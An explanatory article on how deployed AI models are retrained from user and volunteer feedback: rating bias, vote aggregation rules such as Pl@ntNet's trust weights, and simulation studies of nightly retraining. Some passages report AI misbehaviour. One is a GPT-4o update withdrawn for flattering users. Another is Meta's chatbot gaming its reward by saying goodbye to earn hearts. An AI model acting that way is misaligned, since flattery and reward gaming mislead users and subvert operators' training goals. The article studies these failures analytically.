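# Retraining deployed AI models on user and volunteer feedback: how the loop is built, and how it goes wrong

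## What it means to retrain a deployed model on feedback

Retraining a deployed model on feedback means changing an AI system after its release, using data from the people who use it. The data can be ratings, corrections, records of which suggestions users accepted or ignored, or volunteers' votes on what a photograph shows. Chatbots are the best-known case, but the operators of nature apps, astronomy projects and coding assistants also retrain on feedback. Some have done so for longer, and they all face much the same design choices.

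### Weights, training and releases

An AI model takes an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, and computes an output, such as the name of a species or a written answer. The model's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which output it gives for each input. Training sets these weights. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples.

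Answering requests does not change a deployed model's weights. For the model to learn from its use, someone has to collect records of that use and train the model on them.

Fine-tuning starts with weights set by earlier training and adjusts them on newer or narrower data. It is faster than training a model from scratch. iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi and help one another identify them, uses a vision model to suggest a name for each picture. One full training run, begun in 2021 on 27 million photographs of 55,000 taxa (mostly species, with some genera and families), took about four months. iNaturalist used to train all of the model's weights each time. In August 2022 it switched to fine-tuning and released six models in six months, all based on the same source model, while a second source model was training in the background.

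A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's weights. An operator can test it, deploy it, restore it months later or give it to someone else to build on. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on an open-source checkpoint from another company, Moonshot, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A fixed release, such as one of iNaturalist's numbered models, is a named version whose weights do not change until the operator announces the next version. Some operators swap checkpoints without changing the product name, so users can't rely on the name to know whether they are getting a fixed release.

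### Once round the loop

In each cycle of the retraining loop, people give feedback on a deployed model's outputs, the feedback becomes training data, and an updated model replaces the old one. The stages are serve, collect, filter, combine, train, test and deploy. For example, a photograph of a beetle on iNaturalist can go through all of them.

To serve a checkpoint is to let it handle real requests. Someone uploads the beetle, and the model returns a list of likely names.

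Feedback collection begins when that person picks a name from the list or types a different one. Other members then add their own identifications, sometimes much later. When iNaturalist released the first update to the model in 2017, it explained that suggestions people chose that turned out to be wrong become new training data, as do finds the model could not yet name. A contributor is anyone whose feedback can enter training this way, whether a paying customer, a casual visitor or a volunteer.

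Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as the identifications or a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the operator reads as a judgement. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor's engineers tracked whether their model's edits were still in the user's code later on, and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. The programmer was trying to finish a piece of work, not to grade the model. Implicit feedback is plentiful because users produce it in the course of their work, but it is harder to interpret, since people also delete good code when their plans change.

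Filtering removes data the operator cannot or should not train on. iNaturalist includes a species in its model only if there are at least 100 photographs and 60 observations of it, where an observation is one person's record of one organism. It uses no more than five photographs from any single observation. It also limits the number of photographs of very common species. By March 2024, members had uploaded more than 400,000 observations of the western honey bee, but the training set included at most 1,000 photographs of it, with a different selection each month, according to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*.

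The combining stage turns several people's opinions of one item into a single training label. Galaxy Zoo has asked volunteers to sort images of galaxies by shape since 2007. In its first round, a median of 40 people looked at each image (Masters, 2019, *Twelve Years of Galaxy Zoo*). Forty people rarely agree completely, so the project needs an aggregation rule, which either produces one label from the votes or rejects the image. When each edit gets a reaction from only one programmer, this stage pools many such reactions across users.

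Training then produces new weights. For a species model, the label is the right answer, and training pushes the model's output towards it. A chatbot prompt seldom has a single right answer, so developers use a reward signal, a number that scores how good a reply is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which developers have the model write responses to a prompt, rate them using reward signals, and update the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. User ratings can be one of these signals, alongside checks on correctness and safety.

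Before the new checkpoint goes live, the operator tests it on data that wasn't used in training. iNaturalist compared the accuracy of version 2.27 of its model with that of version 2.26 on 1,000 random observations from each major group of organisms, all with identifications that the community had settled (loarie, 2026, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, iNaturalist blog). The set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before release is called its release gate.

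Deployment replaces the old checkpoint with the new one, so a slightly different model identifies the next beetle. Users may not all get the new model at once. iNaturalist's website moved to version 2.27 in January 2026, but the live suggestions in its phone app came from a simplified version 2.20 until July, when the app moved directly to 2.30 (iNaturalist, 2026). During those months, one person using the website and another using live suggestions in the app could get suggestions for the same insect from models several versions apart.

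### Shared weights and personal memory

Many products also adapt to individual users without retraining the model. A chatbot with a memory feature, for example, stores notes about a person ("vegetarian", "prefers short answers") and adds them to the model's input when that person returns. The notes change the answers that person gets, but they don't change the model's weights or the answers other users get.

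Retraining changes the weights that every user shares. If enough contributors mark down cautious answers about medicines, the updated model may become less cautious with people who never rated anything. Retraining is also harder to undo than a stored note. An operator can delete a note to remove its effect on later conversations, but a training example's influence is spread over the weights, so the usual remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it.

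Personal memory can still do harm, but only to the user whose memories are stored. OpenAI found cases in which stored memories made ChatGPT's flattery of a user worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increases flattery.

Some arrangements lie between the two. An operator can change the model's behaviour for everybody without changing its weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. OpenAI did this in April 2025 as a stopgap while it prepared to withdraw a faulty update. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Cursor's model for particular organisations. If such a version has its own weights, one employee's feedback could change the predictions their co-workers receive without affecting other firms' models.

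### Why operators retrain

The most basic reason to retrain a deployed model is data drift, a change over time in the inputs the model receives or in the correct answers to them. The inputs changed in 2017, for example, when members in Taiwan began uploading large numbers of photographs of a lizard, *Sphenomorphus indicus*, that the model then in use could not identify but the next version could. The correct answers change when taxonomists split, merge or rename species, so a label that was correct last year can become wrong even though the animal is the same. Galaxy Zoo has experienced a third kind of drift because its images have come from a series of telescope surveys with different depths and resolutions.

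Behaviour drift is a change over time in what the model outputs for the same input. Data drift can occur without any change to the model's weights, whereas behaviour drift usually comes from the operator's own updates. Some behaviour drift is intended. For example, iNaturalist wants its updated model to correctly name a beetle that an earlier version misnamed. But retraining can also change outputs that nobody meant to change.

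Another reason for developers of coding assistants and chatbots to train on real sessions is that simulated users are poor stand-ins for real ones. Most training of coding models takes place in artificial environments that imitate a programmer's computer, sometimes very well. Jackson and colleagues point out that the person who oversees and redirects the model is much harder to imitate. Researchers have built models that play the user, but these introduce errors of their own. Training on real sessions avoids those errors, though developers must still work out what the real users wanted.

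Finally, labels from use are cheap. At its peak, Galaxy Zoo took in 70,000 classifications an hour from volunteers, a rate that no team of professional astronomers could approach. Cursor's users generate feedback as they work. The operator saves on wages but spends some of the savings on filtering and combining the labels, and it has little control over who contributes. iNaturalist reported in 2024 that its models performed better on species from North America and Europe than on those from South America and Africa, and traced the gap to where its observers live and take their photographs.

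### How often they do it

The time between updates to a deployed model ranges from hours to months. iNaturalist releases a new species model "every month or two", according to loarie. In 2019, Galaxy Zoo's neural network trained on the volunteers' latest classifications at the end of each week, according to Masters. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, in the year to May 2025 without changing its name. In March 2026, Cursor could ship a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours, Jackson and colleagues wrote.

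Recent evidence supports only the iNaturalist figure. After the January 2026 release, iNaturalist released new models in April (iNaturalist, 2026), on 20 May, with more than 1,300 new taxa, and in July. The version number went from 2.27 to 2.30 in that time, so the interval between releases is now closer to two months than to one. The Galaxy Zoo and OpenAI figures describe 2019 and 2025 and don't show what either organization does now.

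Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has since bought Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, and the two companies jointly trained a successor model, Grok 4.5. That month, Cursor's staff told a forum user that they still fully supported Composer 2.5, in RebornGeek's thread *Is cursor grok 4.5 better than composer 2.5?* By November, the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer among its models, and on 30 November Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the product itself had become Grok Build. The five-hour cycle is therefore best read as a record of what one company achieved in early 2026. Cursor said Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of its own data, including users' interactions with code and tools. This feedback went into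 a large named release, so the loop is much slower than Composer's was.

How often a model is retrained is also different from how long a correction takes to reach users. iNaturalist exported the data for version 2.27 on 16 November 2025 and released the model on 7 January 2026, so a volunteer's correction on 17 November had to wait for a later version. In a 2026 discussion on the site's forum, *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works*, one member put the usual wait between correcting labels and seeing a better model at two to four months. Composer's users typically reacted to a suggested edit within an hour, which is a large part of why a five-hour cycle was possible. Volunteers who must find a photograph, study it and agree on a name cannot respond that quickly.

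### What can go wrong

Three worries follow from building a model this way: drift, manipulation and accountability.

The drift that causes concern is a change in the model's behaviour that nobody chose. Feedback measures what people approve of or what they do next, which is not quite the same as what helps them. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter its users. A model's own mistakes can also become training data when people accept a wrong suggestion and the system records their acceptance as a label.

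People can manipulate the model by submitting false corrections because the loop is open to the public. All users share the same weights, so a small group of contributors who lie consistently may be able to change what everyone else sees. Filtering and combining the feedback are the first defenses against such a group, but a faster loop leaves less time to notice it.

Accountability becomes harder because the version of the model that made a prediction may no longer be in service when someone asks about it. Suppose a hospital evaluates a diagnostic program in March and a patient is harmed in June. Someone has to establish which checkpoint was running that day, what feedback had gone into it and who approved the change. Operators do not always tell users much about updates. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be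 subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

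## Collecting feedback and judging what it says

People react to a model's output by rating it, correcting it, writing a follow-up message, or keeping or undoing an edit. These reactions measure different things, and none of them directly measures whether the output was right. Before training on them, an operator has to work out how closely the people who reacted resemble those who didn't, and which reactions to trust.

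### Ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down measures how pleased one person was with one reply when they clicked. Ratings are easy to collect and count, but most replies never get one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the usual rate for deployed language models at between 0.5% and 5% of interactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

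Feedback looks more common when counted by person. Xu, Ju, Lane and colleagues found in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that 31% of users of Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot pressed a thumbs button at some point. To check whether the clicks matched other people's judgments, they asked three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample. The crowdworkers called liked messages good more often than other messages, and disliked messages good much less often.

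Ratings carry information, but they don't include the reason. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, that it was rude, or that the model rightly refused a dangerous request. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. It was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Part of the difficulty is that their training data labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a reply that someone disliked got the same label as one that satisfied someone who didn't give it a heart. Thumbs data has the same weaknesses, and OpenAI used it to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

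### Corrections and follow-up messages

A correction supplies some or all of the right answer. On iNaturalist, a person who replaces the suggested name of a beetle rejects one label and provides another. Chatbot users make corrections in ordinary follow-up messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing.

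Users give feedback in follow-up messages much more often than by clicking a feedback button. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. Later in the conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, since people who get what they want tend to move on or leave.

Finding this feedback among the other messages at scale requires another language model. GPT-4o-mini, given full conversations and a prompt with worked examples, found only 36% of the feedback that the human labellers had found. Of the messages it flagged, 61% were feedback.

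The rare praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused, to encourage more of the same. Training on whatever users praised would reward the model for complying with such requests.

Complaints can be sincere and correct and still be poor training data for a model that everyone shares. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe, get one, and then add that it should be vegan, but the next person who asks may not want a vegan recipe. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model check which complaints in real conversations should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and it put only 47.9% in that group. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of those decisions, so the figure is approximate, but about half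 of the complaints belonged in personal memory rather than in shared weights.

### Edits kept or undone

When a model writes directly into someone's work, every suggestion gets a reaction, because the person must keep, change or delete it. Cursor checked whether edits survived, and engineers at Tencent went further by using the surviving code as the correct answer.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for code completion, where a model fills the gap at the programmer's cursor. The system records the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes one of those two blocks, then takes whatever stands between them as the completion the model should have offered. A second language model trims this text to a length a person could check in a few seconds. After the model was trained on such examples, programmers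 accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

The method needs no rating buttons, and it yields a full corrected answer instead of a yes or no. It relies on programmers feeling responsible for the result and fixing what is wrong before they move on, which is more plausible for code a company will ship than for a quick experiment. Even careful programmers miss bugs and discover them a week later, after the system has stored the example.

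Acceptance has a similar weakness as a measure of success, because people can accept a suggestion and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new completion model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and a 20% increase in characters that users accepted and kept, which leaves out suggestions they deleted.

Feedback becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. An AI agent that reads a folder of spreadsheets and writes a report may get only one verdict on the whole job. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment around this limit in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, reasoning that users can't be expected to evaluate several attempts at the same task. A single verdict can show that the report was bad without showing what the agent should have done differently.

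### Who clicks and who stays silent

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 90% of them are satisfied. If 2% of the 900 satisfied users click thumbs-up and 6% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the operator sees 18 positive clicks and 6 negative ones. Only 75% of the clicks are positive, so satisfaction appears 15 percentage points lower than it is, even though every click was honest. This is an example of response bias, which occurs when the people who give feedback differ from those who don't.

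If the operator knows the two click rates, it can correct the bias by weighting each click by the inverse of its rate. Each thumbs-up stands for 1/0.02 = 50 people, and each thumbs-down for 1/0.06, or about 16.7. The 18 thumbs-ups represent 900 people and the 6 thumbs-downs represent 100, which gives the true figure of 90%.

Operators rarely know those rates. To calculate that 2% of satisfied people click, an operator would have to divide the number of thumbs-ups by the number of satisfied people, and the number of satisfied people is what it is trying to find out. It observes two quantities:

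- thumbs-ups per user = share satisfied × click rate of the satisfied
- thumbs-downs per user = share dissatisfied × click rate of the dissatisfied

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many different situations produce identical clicks:

| Share satisfied | Satisfied people who click | Dissatisfied people who click | Thumbs-ups per 1,000 users | Thumbs-downs per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
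| 90% | 2% | 6% | 18 | 6 |
| 75% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 18 | 6 |
| 50% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 18 | 6 |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the ratings users gave to replies from Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024, and 73.4% in November. It warns that users chose whether to rate, so those who did may differ from typical users. The percentages alone can't show whether half of all users were satisfied or nearly all of them.

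Morandi and Viswanathan measured how badly the usual corrections can fail. They took about 10,000 replies that GPT-4 had scored, 62% of them as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to click when dissatisfied. A plain average of the clicks gave an estimate of 26% good. Weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because that method depends on satisfied and dissatisfied people clicking equally often within a topic.

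Their own method adds the rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. It estimated 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. This is much better, but the 7% was the exact midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew that rate, and an operator with a real product would start from a worse guess.

A more dependable approach is to have people grade a random sample of conversations, including those that no user rated, and compare their grades with the clicks. Grading costs money, though a modest sample is enough to check an average. The comparison doesn't show whether any particular click was deserved, which is what matters when that click will become a training example.

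### What happens when a model learns from reactions every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) is the most detailed test of this question so far. It ran 127 simulations in which a language model worked through tasks by day and retrained each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. The runs lasted from 14 days to a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Training left the original weights fixed and changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

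Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Thirty times a day, the model read a shopper's request, searched 1,000 products and tried to buy a suitable one. A simulated shopper then reacted in words. Kongsilp measured progress with 50 shopping tasks that the model never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. Without retraining, the model scored about 14.

Kongsilp compared five judges:

| Judge | How it decides which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
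|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Uses the true outcome, which a real product wouldn't have | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Reads the shopper's reaction by a fixed rule, without error | 42 |
| Self | The model reviews its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| Both | The model reviews its own work and also sees the shopper's words | 23 |
| Feedback sense | A separate small model reads the shopper's words and next action, but never sees the result | 40, 23 and 45 for three successive versions |

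The three versions of the feedback sense were tested in separate experiments, the second and third with a less straightforward shopper, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the rest.

Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. After a week, the "self" runs averaged 55, not far behind the oracle's 62. By day 14, every self-judging run had fallen below its score from the week before. Kongsilp also ran five new "both" runs for a year. They ended with an average of 5, while a year-long run with the oracle ended at 61. Three other adapter designs didn't prevent the decline.

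The feedback sense was meant to avoid this problem, because the model can't influence a separate judge that never changes. Its first version worked with a shopper who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced shoppers who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment. Two of the five runs with the second version reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

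Each of the three runs had trained that night on one to three failures that the judge had scored as successes. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper said that was fine, thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this the top score, with 92% confidence, and the model trained on the failed attempt. From then on, 96% to 100% of the attempts those three runs learned from were failures.

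The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

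The four good runs then declined, from scores between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they did no better than models that judged themselves. Yet only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. Because clear approval was rare, they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the oracle. The cause of the decline is unknown. Too few lessons may explain it, but Kongsilp didn't test an oracle restricted to two a day, and some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

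Tan and colleagues tried to get more out of scarce feedback. After each task, their agent made extra attempts in a copy of the workspace and graded them against criteria built from the user's one verdict. This improved the agents more than the other methods the researchers compared. However, their simulated user graded each piece of work against a hidden checklist, which gave it accurate information about how well the agent had done.

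Kongsilp's last experiment tested feedback from users who can't tell whether the agent has succeeded. It used τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, in which success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. A customer would ask to cancel their flights, the agent would fail to do it, and the customer would sincerely thank it. The feedback sense correctly classified such thanks as approval. As a result, 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days.

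The fall isn't all due to mistaken thanks, because the same model also dropped from 23% to 13% with the oracle as judge. That drop apparently happened because most of the model's successes came from the airline tasks and it did worse on the others. With three runs for each judge, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference is clearer on the airline tasks, where the oracle runs all ended at 35% and the runs that learned from customers' reactions averaged 2%.

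Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that runs with more failures always finished lower. As Kongsilp acknowledges, this overstates the effect of these failures on the score. A model that has already collapsed produces only failures, so low scores also cause bad lessons. Without the oracle's runs, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

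The first night gives cleaner evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a feedback sense, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it never learned anything.

The study has serious limits. The models are tiny, and larger ones may judge their own work better. In WebShop, the models learned little more than to complete a purchase; the products they bought were no better matched to the requests. A habit that simple is probably easier to destroy than a broad skill. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The instructions for building the third feedback sense included an example almost identical to the polite shopper above, so its success with such shoppers isn't an independent test. The mechanism could carry over to a commercial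 chatbot, since real people also thank assistants for work they can't check, but the exact numbers probably won't.

### Is user feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints from real conversations could help produce better training data, with discouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini improve replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone. They then trained two models, each with about 7 billion weights, on the new replies. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered scores in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without. One explanation they offer is that the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes, which is unhelpful when a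 request is already precise.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute that the feedback itself is to blame. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for a small model and from 70% to 89% for a large one. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision just 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic scoring, so they may have missed some real improvements.

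This reply is only partly convincing. On the real conversations, human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed. More importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer in front of it. Retraining requires the lesson to carry over to other people's questions, and a complaint that is very useful for repairing one answer can be harmful when used for retraining.

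Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tackle that difference directly. Their system splits each message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. It sorts the points into three groups:

- **Fix:** something any valid answer needed, such as a factual correction.
- **Spec:** a preference that a valid answer could do without, such as an analogy from the kitchen.
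- **Null:** anything that offers no reliable lesson, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

In real conversations, one model classified 19% of the feedback points as fixes, 43% as preferences and 38% as having no reliable lesson. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while preferences train a separate adapter that checks each new answer and suggests a refinement only where one seems needed.

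The separation made a small difference. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, the full system raised a model's score from 49.8 to 53.2. When Li and colleagues trained fixes and preferences into the default behaviour together, the score reached only 51.1. With real feedback, the improvement on real users' questions was about one percentage point. Li and colleagues also found that feedback was fully usable, meaning relevant, specific and clear about what to change, in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but 50.4% of tasks with real users. Results from simulated users, including those of Tan and colleagues, may therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

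Meta's experiment with hearts points to a problem other than noise. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were plentiful in total, clearly positive and linked to people continuing to use the chatbot. Their model for predicting hearts was also accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

They then made predicted hearts part of the reward signal for a new version and tested it on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The strongest setting increased hearts by 28%, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. It also lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16% and raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.7% to 2.8%. Hearts reliably measured warmth, and the training increased warmth at the expense of usefulness. People often add a heart to a friendly farewell,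 so the model had started saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in a way its designers did not intend.

### Two questions to ask of any reaction

These results suggest checking that the user knew the outcome and gave a clear verdict on it before using their reaction to teach a model whether an answer was right.

A shopper who opens the basket and writes "I said size 9" passes on both counts, having seen the result and given a clear verdict on it. The shopper who thanked the model for trying to find loafers knew it had bought nothing but gave no clear verdict, so it is safest to leave that reaction out rather than count it as good or bad. The airline customer gave a clear verdict but couldn't see whether the flights were cancelled. Their thanks may be good evidence about the agent's manner, but only the database can show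 whether it did the job.

By the same test, edits that users keep are often better evidence than hearts. A programmer who runs the code and keeps it has checked at least part of the result, but someone who adds a heart to an explanation of a medicine's side effects usually can't check it.

Applying the test strictly discards good examples. Kongsilp's most careful judge rejected nearly nine in ten of the model's real successes because the shopper hadn't clearly approved of them. A reaction can also pass and still be a personal preference, like the vegan pasta. And some users can't pass the test on their own. Someone who photographs a beetle and accepts iNaturalist's suggestion has given a clear answer, but they asked because they didn't know the name. Other people who can identify the beetle must do so independently before that answer becomes a reliable label.

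## Combining many people's input into one training label

When several people identify the beetle in the same photograph, their answers may not match. Aggregation rules differ in how much weight they give each person and how much agreement they require before the photograph gets a label.

### Counting every vote equally

Majority vote uses the name that most people chose as the label. It always produces a label, so a photograph named by a single beginner counts as much in training as one that ten people agree on.

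iNaturalist is stricter, as Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, explain. An observation needs at least two identifications, and at least two-thirds of the people who identified it must agree. All members' votes have equal weight. Two matching votes are enough, and a split of two to one just passes, but three to two fails. Members can also vote for a genus or family, so the community can settle on a broad group first and refine it later.

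A higher threshold lets fewer wrong labels through, but it also discards correct ones. The losses are likely to be worst for rare species, because few people can confirm their labels.

### Estimating how each person errs

Counting every vote equally ignores evidence about who tends to be right. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key. Their model describes each person with a table, called a confusion matrix, that has a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the person might give. Each entry is the probability that the person gives the column's answer when the row's answer is true.

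The calculation can start from the majority labels. It fills in everyone's table as if those labels were correct, then uses the tables to work out how probable each label is. It updates the tables using these probabilities and repeats the process until the results stop changing.

Suppose two volunteers call almost every galaxy smooth. They say "smooth" for 95% of smooth galaxies, but also for 90% of galaxies with features such as spiral arms. A third volunteer says "featured" for 80% of featured galaxies and only 10% of smooth ones. The first two call a new galaxy smooth and the third calls it featured, so the majority label is "smooth". But the probability of getting these three answers is:

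- 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.648 if the galaxy is featured
- 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.090 if it is smooth

If smooth and featured galaxies are equally common, the probability that the galaxy is featured is 0.648 / (0.648 + 0.090), or 88%. The first two votes have little effect on this result because those volunteers would probably have said "smooth" whichever kind it was.

With two possible answers, each person's table has four entries. Lefort and colleagues worked with 11,425 plant species, which would mean about 130 million entries per person and roughly 10^14 for all 823,251 users. More than 310,000 of those users had voted only once, so the tables could not be filled in.

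A simpler option is to give each person a single trust weight, which multiplies their vote. Some rounds of Galaxy Zoo used the formula w = (k/0.6)^8.5, capped at 1, where k measures how consistent a volunteer's answers are with other people's. Anyone with a k of 0.6 or more keeps full weight. At 0.5 the weight drops to 0.21, and at 0.3 it is almost zero. Ordinary disagreement therefore doesn't reduce a volunteer's weight, and only people who nearly always disagree with others lose almost all of theirs.

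The weighting formula mainly removed a few volunteers who had labelled hundreds of images "star or artifact", an answer that took them straight to the next picture. In a later round, from October 2022 to May 2023, that answer led to further questions instead. *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (2025) reports that the behaviour disappeared. The formula would have reduced the weight of only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers, so the team did not use it.

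Measuring skill by agreement with other voters works less well when most voters are beginners. A botanist who correctly names a rare plant may be outnumbered by people who mistake it for a common one, and the botanist's votes would then be given less weight.

### Pl@ntNet's trust weights

Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app developed by French research institutes, bases trust on the number of different species a person has identified correctly. The procedure that Lefort and colleagues describe has six steps:

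1. Give every user a starting weight of 0.74.
2. For each observation, add up the weights of the users behind each proposed species. The species with the largest total becomes the provisional label.
3. Mark the label as valid if the total weight behind it is at least 2 and makes up at least 0.7 of all the weight cast on that observation.
4. Count the species each user has identified correctly. A species counts as one if the user named it in an observation of their own that is now valid, and as one-tenth if they only voted for it on other people's observations. Round the total to get n.
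5. Give each user a new weight, w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, and repeat until the results settle.

People's own observations count for more because someone standing next to a plant can see more than a photograph shows. The formula produces weights like these:

| Species correctly identified (n) | Trust weight (w) |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
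| 100 | 8.23 |
| 1,000 | 28.38 |

It takes at least three newcomers who agree to validate a label. Three have a combined weight of 2.22, while two have only 1.48. A user with eight species can validate a label alone.

Suppose a user with 100 species names a plant, and newcomers all propose the same different species. With four newcomers against it, the expert's label still has 74% of the weight and remains valid. A fifth brings its share down to 69%, below the required 70%, so the observation drops out of the training data. Twelve newcomers have a combined weight of 8.88, which is more than the expert's 8.23, so the provisional label changes to their species. That label has only 52% of the weight, though, and would need 26 newcomers behind it to become valid. These figures describe a single pass through the procedure, before step 5 recalculates anyone's weight.

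Pl@ntNet still works this way. *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues, November 2026) describes the same combination of trust scores and thresholds as Lefort and colleagues' paper, published in *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* in 2025. By November 2026, the shared database had grown to 30 million observations of 85,000 species, and the models trained on 18 million labelled images.

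The exact constants are less certain. Slides from a talk by the Pl@ntNet team, published by the Collège de France (2024), give a newcomer a weight of 0.3 and a user with five species 1.2, while the formula above gives 0.74 and 1.60. At a weight of 0.3, reaching a total of 2 would take seven newcomers instead of three.

### How the rules compare

Lefort and colleagues tested four rules on 9.0 million votes covering 6.7 million observations of plants in south-western Europe. The rules were majority vote, the two-thirds rule, Pl@ntNet's own rule, and one that weights people by how often they agree with the majority. The researchers identified 98 users as expert botanists and treated those users' answers as the truth, which gave them 26,811 observations for scoring the rules. Voters had disagreed on 1,263 of these.

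| Rule | Labels that match the expert's | Experts' species recovered where voters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | 99% | almost 90% |
| Weighted by agreement with the majority | 98% | 73% |
| Majority vote | 97% | 71% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 41% |

The scoring counted every observation without a valid label as an error, so the 40% that the two-thirds rule got "wrong" includes plants it left unlabelled. About 36% of the test observations seem to have had no vote except the expert's. The two-thirds rule can't label those, so its score could not exceed about 64%. Majority vote automatically gets them right, because the expert's vote is also the answer used for scoring.

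Pl@ntNet's rule also had an advantage, because the experts' votes were among those being combined, and a rule that gives heavy weight to experienced users will tend to agree with them. The disputed observations are a better test, since the votes there included answers other than the expert's, but the rule still has the same advantage.

The stronger evidence against the two-thirds rule is how much data it would discard. It validated only 23% of the 6.7 million observations. The observations had 9.0 million votes in total, so at least 65% of them must have had just one. That reflects how Pl@ntNet's users vote, so the result doesn't show how well the rule works on iNaturalist. Comparing labels also doesn't show which rule would train the best model.

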